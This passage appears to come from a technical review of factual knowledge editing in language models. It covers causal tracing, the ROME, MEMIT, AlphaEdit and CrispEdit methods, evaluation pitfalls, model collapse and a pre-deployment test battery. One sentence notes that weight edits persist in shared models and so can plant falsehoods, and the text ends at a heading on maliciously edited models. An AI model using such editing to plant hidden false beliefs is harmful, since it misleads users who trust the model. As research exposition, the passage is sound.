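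Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to 8.4%. Restoring the original activations had the largest effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the subject's last token in the middle layers. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from there. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points, even though the noise was still present in the subject's input tokens.

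Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's output had almost no effect. The trace can therefore identify a broad band of layers but not a single layer within it.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream but kept that token's MLP outputs corrupted. Restoring an early layer now did little, but restoring a later one still worked. This suggests that the middle MLP layers add something that the early layers lack. They proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

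On average, the decisive token is at the end of the subject's name, but some facts differ. When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, for instance, the decisive token is "Windows".

### The rank-one edit

If the proposal is right, changing one middle MLP layer should be enough to replace a fact. Meng and colleagues call their method for doing this ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

ROME changes the layer's output matrix W, whose columns are the output vectors of the layer's neurons. If k is the vector of the neurons' activations at a token, the layer's output is Wk. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate memory entry. ROME instead treats the whole of k as the key and Wk as the value, so a fact doesn't need its own neuron.

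To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME goes through three steps:

1. Find the key k\* for the subject. The researchers put 50 short random texts in front of "The Space Needle", record the layer's activations at the last token, and average them.
2. Find a value v\* that produces the new answer. They search by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A second term in the search penalizes changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
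3. Change W so that k\* now produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already handles and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training chose W to minimize the squared error between WK and V, which implies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimize the same error, but with the constraint W′k\* = v\*. The standard technique for this (Lagrange multipliers) adds an unknown vector Λ to enforce the constraint:

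W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this means

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and setting the result equal to v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator, v\* − Wk\*, is the desired output minus the layer's current output. C measures how strongly the existing keys point in each direction, and its inverse shifts the edit away from directions that other text uses heavily. The denominator scales the change so that k\* produces exactly v\*. The added matrix is rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, so it can only add a multiple of Λ to the output, whatever the input.

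Nobody has a list of a trained model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two neurons and a two-dimensional output. W is the identity matrix, so every key is its own value, and C is also the identity matrix. The subject's key is k\* = (1, 0) and the new value is v\* = (1, 2).

The current output is Wk\* = (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 2). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 2), and the new matrix is

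W′ = [1 0; 2 1]

with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The subject's key now gives (1, 2), as intended. But suppose another subject has the key (0.6, 0.8). Its output used to be (0.6, 0.8) and is now (0.6, 2.0). This key overlaps with k\* by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the edit. A key of (0, 1) has no overlap, and its output stays the same.

A more realistic C reduces this spillover for common keys but can increase it for rare ones. Suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) occurs nine more times in other text, so that C has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.676, −0.432) and Λ is about (0, 2.96). The output for (0.6, 0.8) becomes about (0.6, 0.98), which is much closer to the original. However, the rarer key (0, 1) now gives about (0, −0.28) instead of (0, 1).

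Some spillover is necessary. The subject's key changes slightly with the text before it, and the edit carries over to new contexts only because their keys overlap with k\*. The same overlap changes the answers for similar subjects.

The key also depends only on the subject and the text before it, so it is the same for "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by". The edit therefore adds the same vector in both cases, and later layers have to use it when the prompt is about location and ignore it when the prompt is about the architect. The penalty in the second step encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

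ROME's edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris won't necessarily name it when asked for a landmark in Paris. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

### Three measures of success

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures:

- Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to paraphrases of that prompt.
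- Specificity is how often it still answers correctly about facts that should not have changed.

The exact tests vary. On zsRE, a set of short-answer questions, the model's top prediction must be correct. In 2022, ROME's efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 99.8% and its generalization was 88.1%. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still cites these scores to show how precise editing can be. Specificity was only 24.2%, but the unedited model scored the same because it got most of the unrelated questions wrong. Randomly chosen questions are also a weak test of specificity, because spillover is most likely to affect similar subjects.

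Meng and colleagues therefore built Counterfact, which has 21,919 records. Each asks for a false answer that the model considers unlikely, and tests specificity on similar subjects that share the original answer. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. These are the scores for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

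| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Almost every method can make a model repeat the new answer, so efficacy alone is a weak test of an edit. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded at this but also changed many neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes left most neighbouring facts intact but failed on half of the paraphrases. ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on both neighbouring facts and paraphrases.

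The test is lenient, though, since an edited model passes even if it gives "Paris" a probability of 3% and "Seattle" 2%. With ROME, the new answer was more probable than the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompt but only 63 points on paraphrases.

Longer generated texts give a better idea of what an edit has changed. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the field of Pierre Curie, a physicist. After the edit with ROME, the model described Curie as working with "a fellow physician" and inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The vaccine claim shows that an edited model may generate other false claims to go with the new one. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning,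 but somewhat less fluent.

### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits builds up. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it worked well for up to 10 edits but was getting worse at 32. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), much of the same team introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once.

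MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. First, it doesn't force any key to produce its new value exactly. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the differences between the desired and current outputs, the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ replaces C and includes a constant factor that sets how much weight the old associations get. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ as the identity, the subject's key would produce (1, 1), halfway between the old output (1, 0) and the requested (1, 2). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods balance preserving old associations against memorizing new ones, and that MEMIT's softer condition gives it an exact formula for a whole batch.

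Second, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, where tracing suggested that MLPs mattered. For each fact, the researchers first find the residual stream vector after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. They then edit the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. They rerun the model after editing each layer, because the edit changes the keys in all later layers. If one layer supplies too little, the next ones make up the difference.

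These are the results of inserting 10,000 Counterfact edits into GPT-J. Fluency measures how varied the generated text is, and it drops when the model repeats itself.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
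| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME's scores of about 50% mean that the edited model chose between the old and new answers roughly at random. MEND's specificity is high only because its edits had almost no effect. MEMIT did far better, but it still lost about ten points of specificity, and ROME generalized better for small numbers of edits.

Even a single edit can make a model produce nonsense. Later methods correct for this, and Barez and colleagues report that two of them, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, greatly reduce side effects.

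### Other ways to change an answer

ROME and MEMIT are "locate-and-edit" methods. Youssef and colleagues distinguish them from two other families.

Hypernetwork methods, such as MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to produce the edits. MEND's network takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for the new fact and converts it into a weight change intended to leave other facts unchanged. Training this network takes time, but each edit is then fast. MEND can edit ten facts in LLaMA-7B in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds.

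Memory-based methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, GRACE and WISE store new facts separately, and the system consults this store when a question seems to concern one of them. Youssef and colleagues also include in this family methods that put the new fact in the prompt. One of these, IKE, gives the model the new fact along with about 30 examples of how to use such facts. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) notes that memory-based methods need extra storage or longer prompts. The change is easy to undo, but it disappears if someone runs the model without the store or the prompt. An edit to the weights remains when the model is copied or shared, which also makes weight editing useful for planting falsehoods.

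### Does a trace show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of their tracing results. Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits generalized best in the middle layers, roughly where the traces had peaked. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the match should also hold for individual facts, so a fact that traces to layer 18 should be easier to edit there than at layer 6.

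Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many of them traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, the researchers applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

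ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Scores at layer 6 correlated at −0.13 with the tracing effect, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These numbers partly reflect how easy the task is. When nearly every edit scores close to 100%, there is little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% is probably so high largely because ROME did badly at one layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used a different model, data set, editing method or way of locating facts.

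They also tried tasks that should depend more on where the old fact is stored, including erasing the fact, strengthening it, and making the model answer correctly even with noise added to the subject. Causal tracing clearly helped only with the last task, which closely resembles tracing itself. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. Information about the subject builds up in the residual stream across layers, and a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others wrote. On this view, tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a normal run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, which implies that editing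 could work in many places and that a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes the last point more strongly by showing that a rank-one edit is approximately equivalent to patching a single direction in a layer's activations. Such a patch can work through a normally unused pathway. According to the paper, these pathways should exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate. Rank-one edits that change a fact should therefore exist in those layers whether or not the layers help to recall it. ROME's second step searches for any vector that leads to the new answer, so it may well find one that works through such a pathway.

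The rank-one formula applies to any matrix, because it treats the matrix as a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

A small case study from July 2026 shows that an edit may not replace the stored fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) multiplied GPT-2 XL's residual stream by the unembedding matrix after each layer to see which next tokens ranked highest at that point. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first hint of South Africa appeared among the top ten tokens at layer 39 of 48. After ROME edited layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had swapped one stored country for another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

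They also found that tracing can identify a different layer for the same fact when the wording changes. Three sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they cast doubt on the idea that tracing can identify the one layer to edit.

Researchers often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits a model's moral judgements, uses the default layer from EasyEdit, a popular library of editing methods. This is reasonable given Hase and colleagues' results. The older interpretation still appears in surveys. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites ROME as showing that researchers can locate where facts are written.

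### Can better localization help?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, in reply to Hase and colleagues, that some ways of locating facts are more useful for editing than others. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that convert it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select the latter, because they directly change the logits. Editing them can suppress an answer in one format while the fact remains available in another. Fine-tuning only the components that look up the fact made edits more robust.

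This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, because the two studies locate facts differently and have different goals. Editing any of many layers can make a model say "Paris" in response to one prompt. Removing "Seattle" however the question is worded is harder, and where the model gets the information may matter for that task. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers can hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

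### Where newer models hold facts

The early studies used GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In GPT and most Llama models, the effect peaked in the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as in the early studies. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers also had a large effect, in some models larger than that of the MLPs.

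A second test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream but held one type of component at its corrupted output in the layers where the tracing effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the MLPs removed 84% of the restored effect, while holding attention removed only 8%. They argue that the test understates attention's role because information can take other routes around a blocked layer. When they instead set the attention outputs of five neighbouring early layers in Qwen to zero, the model produced substantially fewer related words about the subject.

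This shows that Qwen needs early attention to recall facts, but not that the facts are stored there. The last token of "Space Needle" represents only the end of a word until attention brings in the tokens before it, and the MEMIT paper attributes this assembly of the subject's name to early attention. Blocking early attention would harm recall even if the MLPs held all the facts. Restoring it could also help for the same reason, by supplying the name that the noise had hidden.

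The two-site pattern also appears in masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four models it traced, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an early site at the subject's last token, mostly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer's position, mostly in attention. Gradient estimates and MLP ablations pointed to the same early site.

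Choe and colleagues recommend that people editing facts in Qwen models target attention more than MLPs. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) likewise notes that most editing research has focused on MLP output matrices and largely overlooked what attention modules store. The recommendation is worth testing, but it rests on the assumption that an edit will work best where a trace peaks, which failed in GPT-J. To test it, researchers would need to edit the same facts in both attention and MLP modules and compare efficacy, generalization and specificity.

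## Unintended damage from edits, and how to test for it

The usual scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity come from short prompts and often compare only the probabilities of two answers. An edited model can do well on all three and still contradict the new fact when asked about it indirectly, apply it to the wrong people, or lose the ability to write a sentence.

### Consequences that don't follow

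Changing one fact usually changes others. Suppose someone edits a model to name Angela Merkel as president of France. Some related answers should then change, while others should stay the same:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Angela Merkel |
| Who is married to the president of France? | Brigitte Macron | Joachim Sauer |
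| Where was the president of France born? | Amiens | Hamburg |
| Who is married to Emmanuel Macron? | Brigitte Macron | Brigitte Macron |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris |

In 2023 Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a test set for such consequences, which they call ripple effects. MQuAKE, from the same year, uses multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts. If an edit has made Merkel the president of France, the model has to get from France to Merkel and from Merkel to Sauer to name the president's spouse. If it still answers "Brigitte Macron", the edit has changed its answer about who is president but not what it concludes from that fact.

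*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured portability, how often a model can use an edited fact in a question that depends on it. ROME raised Llama 3 8B's success on the edited questions from 22% to 99%, but its portability only from 22% to 58%. Portability after editing was slightly lower for Mistral 7B (54%) and Qwen2.5 7B (56%).

One plausible reason is that ROME searches for a vector that makes the model output a name. To find the spouse, the model must also do a second lookup on that name, but the layers that could do this may already have run by the time the name appears in the residual stream.

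Sometimes an edited model gives the new fact in one prompt format but not in another. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited answers to zsRE questions, then tested the same facts with sentences to complete. About 70% of the successful edits failed this test. For example, after an edit that gave Martha Neumark's year of birth as 1904, GPT-2 XL continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

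A developer could also edit the fact's consequences, but there may be many, and each extra edit risks further damage. Putting the new fact in the prompt seems to do more to help the model draw inferences from it. IKE, which does this, reached only 60% edit success on Llama 3 8B in Mao and colleagues' tests, but its portability was about 51%, so the drop from stating the fact to using it was much smaller.

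### Drift towards the new answer

If an edit changes someone's native language to English, CounterFact might test specificity with the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English".

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues made this test harder by putting the edited statement before the prompt. The input first states that the first person's native language is English, then gives the sentence about Montesquieu for the model to complete. On such prompts, edited models that had passed the standard test shifted towards the edit's answer.

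This fits how a rank-one edit works. In the standard prompt, the edit affects Montesquieu only as far as his key overlaps with the edited one. In the harder prompt, the edited subject is present, so the edit takes full effect, and attention heads can carry the result to the end of the text. An unedited model might also favour "English" when that word is in the prompt, so researchers need to run the same test on it for comparison.

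Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also use the KL divergence to measure how much an edit changes the whole distribution of next tokens. If p is a token's probability before the edit and q its probability afterwards, the KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. Suppose an edit moves "French" from 0.8 to 0.5 and "English" from 0.1 to 0.4, and doesn't change the probability of any other token. The model still passes the standard test, but the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.24, which reveals the shift.

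### Single edits that destroy a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit can ruin a model. They applied the Counterfact edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model. GPT-2 XL collapsed in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21. Each count is less than 0.4% of the 21,919 edits, so earlier studies may have missed the problem because they reported averages.

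They used perplexity to detect collapse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next token, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.02 has a perplexity of 50. GPT-J's perplexity on their sample of ordinary sentences was about that before editing, and the worst edit raised it to 184,391. GPT-J's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

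An edit can badly damage a model's general abilities without lowering its specificity score. After an edit that changed the maker of Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect specificity score but a perplexity of 6,275. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero for specificity but left the model's general abilities intact.

#### A mistake in the code

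ROME divides each update by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, where k\* is the subject's key, averaged over many random texts placed in front of the subject. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that in some places, including one of the two in the divisor, the published code replaced this average with the key from the prompt with nothing in front.

The divisor is a weighted squared length when the same key is used in both places, so it is always positive and rarely tiny, but it can be close to zero when the keys differ. For example, if C is the identity matrix, the averaged key is (1, 0) and the bare key is (0.05, 1), then the divisor drops from 1 to 0.05. This makes the change to the weights about 20 times too large.

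*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently identified the same mistake and explained why it is usually harmless. In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that destroyed the model. Nearly all the destructive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject, such as "Canada", at the start of the prompt. These models represent the first token of a text very differently from later ones, so the bare key of such a subject differs greatly from the average. Llama models mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers insert a special token at the start. When the researchers removed that token, the Llama models collapsed too.

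Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse. For the edits that had caused GPT-2 XL to collapse, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But most of these edits now failed, with an efficacy of 5% in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because the test prompts still began with the subject. Adding random text before the test prompts raised efficacy to 100% in both models, although generalization stayed at 17% and 33%.

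### Damage that builds up

Sequential editing means applying edits one after another to the same model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tried this with the original ROME on several random sets of 1,000 Counterfact edits. New edits succeeded almost every time until the model suddenly broke, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit. The model then lost nearly all the earlier edits and failed at ordinary language tasks, and further edits no longer worked.

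A single bad edit caused each breakdown. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits, and they also broke an unedited model. But the model had been getting worse before the disabling edit, losing neighbouring facts and some earlier edits. MEMIT also broke down on GPT-J, after about 1,400 single edits. The edit at which it failed did not break an unedited model, so in this case the damage had accumulated.

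*Rebuilding ROME* reports that the corrected ROME made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. Efficacy was 98% and generalization 96%, compared with 62% and 59% for the original code. Specificity was only 60%, compared with 81% when the same edits were applied separately. The general decline also continued, which Gupta and colleagues describe as an inherent limitation of ROME.

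Ordinary test sets contain few dangerous edits, so *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* also tested the 107 edits that had collapsed at least one model. When these were applied in sequence, almost every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT did not collapse, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write similar cases and kept the 469 that collapsed GPT-2 XL when made with ROME. They called this stress test HardEdit.

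### Success under realistic conditions

An edited model that still works normally may not give the new answer when asked for it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took questions that Llama 2 7B Chat had answered wrongly and used six methods to insert the right answers, one at a time. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation. Scores varied widely by method, from 61% for a form of fine-tuning and 59% for corrected ROME down to 1% for GRACE.

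Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator feeds the model the question together with the correct answer and checks its prediction at each position. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but the model would have generated "Marie Curie". The model gets the first word wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. If each word is one token, the model scores two out of three, even though it would not have produced the correct answer on its own.

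The evaluator also checks only as much of the output as the length of the correct answer, so an output that starts correctly looks perfect even if it goes wrong afterwards. For example, one edited model replied "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept going. Another, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are in per cent:

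| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model generates its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

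Except with GRACE, scores fall more when the model generates text until it stops on its own than when teacher forcing is removed. Although a user would see any error that follows a right answer, some of that drop reflects a failure to stop more than a lack of knowledge, because such answers are marked wrong.

Sequential editing did far worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the methods averaged about 10%, and corrected ROME scored 0.1% on all three models tested. This seems to conflict with the finding that it still worked after 5,000 edits on GPT-J. Stricter scoring explains only part of the difference, since ROME scored just 3% to 11% even with teacher forcing. The models and facts also differed, so the GPT-J result may not apply to newer models. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, although its success rate stayed below 30%. A developer who expects more edits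 should therefore keep the full list and reapply it to the original weights in one batch, instead of editing the already edited model.

Newer work has started to adopt the stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core metric, on the grounds that teacher forcing hides how early errors lead to later ones.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions that other facts use

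MEMIT has to trade new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old facts don't use:

1. Collect the layer's keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue near zero marks a direction that these keys hardly use.
3. Put the eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues into a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ, which removes everything outside those directions.
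4. Use ΔP in place of any weight change Δ. Since PK₀ is close to zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ is almost the same as WK₀, and the layer's outputs for the old facts barely change.

The method then chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term fits the new keys K₁ to their values V₁, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys K_p of earlier edits.

The two-neuron layer from the ROME example shows both the benefit and the drawback. ROME changed the output for (1, 0) to (1, 2), but 0.6 of the edit spilled over to the key (0.6, 0.8). To protect that key, AlphaEdit can use only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). Without the last two terms, the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, −0.5). It gives (1, 2) for the edited key and leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But it also changes the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) to (0, −0.5), which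 ROME had left at (0, 1). If AlphaEdit also had to protect (0, 1), no direction would remain and the edit would be impossible.

An MLP layer in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, far fewer than the 100,000 protected keys, so few directions are completely unused. Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, which makes room for edits but makes the mathematical guarantee only approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys.

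After 2,000 sequential Counterfact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.9% and its generalization 94.2%, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But AlphaEdit's specificity fell to 67.9% from the unedited model's 89.5%, so its edits also changed some other knowledge.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same three scores but couldn't reproduce the published result for how well longer texts agree with the edit. When they made up to 10,000 edits, performance was maintained through 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent across newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Large numbers of edits also weakened general skills and changed when models refused requests, which matters for safety even if every edited fact is harmless.

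### CrispEdit and separate memories

AlphaEdit protects a layer's outputs, but many changes to those outputs have no effect on what the model says. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, therefore protect the model's performance directly. They measure its loss (its average prediction error) on a sample of ordinary text and estimate how a weight change δ would affect it:

change in loss ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

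The matrix G describes the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises in each direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and only 0.00005 in the second. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts but removes the part of each step that lies in high-curvature directions. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a given layer, the directions AlphaEdit allows all have zero curvature, so CrispEdit allows edits in at least as many directions. Storing G for a large model would take too much memory, so CrispEdit uses a compact approximation.

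They compared methods after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, letting the model write its own answers. These are the results for Counterfact, in per cent. MMLU consists of exam questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. LocBF-FT is ordinary fine-tuning of one carefully chosen layer.

| | Edits, with task instructions | Edits, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
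| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| LocBF-FT | 61.1 | 10.9 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |

In Barez and colleagues' results, CrispEdit clearly reduced side effects, but AlphaEdit still cut the model's GSM8K score by about half. CrispEdit was also faster, taking about three minutes compared with almost six hours.

CrispEdit performs poorly when questions come without task instructions. In that setting it gave the new answer only 38% of the time, and only 28% on another data set, WikiBigEdit, where AlphaEdit scored 74%. On paraphrased Counterfact questions, CrispEdit scored 56% with instructions and 32% without.

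Another option is the memory-based method in *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), which stores all edits in a second matrix added next to one MLP output matrix. Each edit changes only some of the added matrix's columns, chosen by which neurons are most active on the edited prompt, so different edits overlap less. For each new prompt, the system compares the pattern of active neurons with those of the stored edits. If the best match is close enough, it switches on that edit's columns, and otherwise the model runs without edits. Wang and colleagues tested this on up to 15,000 edits. This makes the matching step a source of risk, because the system will miss paraphrases if the threshold is too strict and apply edits to unrelated questions if it is too loose.

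### A test battery

A developer could run the following tests before using an edited model:

1. Save the original weights and record the unedited model's results on every test below. Many scores mean little without this comparison.
2. Ask for each new fact as a question and as a sentence to complete, in several wordings, with and without the instructions that the finished system will use. Let the model write its own answer and decide when to stop, then judge the whole answer.
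3. Ask multi-hop questions that depend on the new fact. Use only those where the unedited model knows the other facts in the chain, so that a wrong answer points to the edit.
4. Check other facts about the same subject and facts about similar subjects. Repeat the second group with the edited statement in front, and compare full probability distributions as well as top answers.
5. After every edit or batch, measure the size of the weight change and the perplexity on varied text. Fifty sentences are enough to catch a collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* sets the limit at 1,000, but this is too lenient for approving a model. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of only 100, up from 37, yet its score on a set of factual questions had dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%.
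6. Test general skills, including mathematics and following instructions, along with refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
7. If more edits will follow, rehearse the whole sequence on a copy and go beyond the planned number. Retest the earliest edits after each batch, and include difficult cases such as those in HardEdit.
8. Set the pass marks in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a model which passes should go to users in stages, with monitoring, a record of every change and a way to restore the previous version.

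## Maliciously edited models: the evidence, detection and reversal

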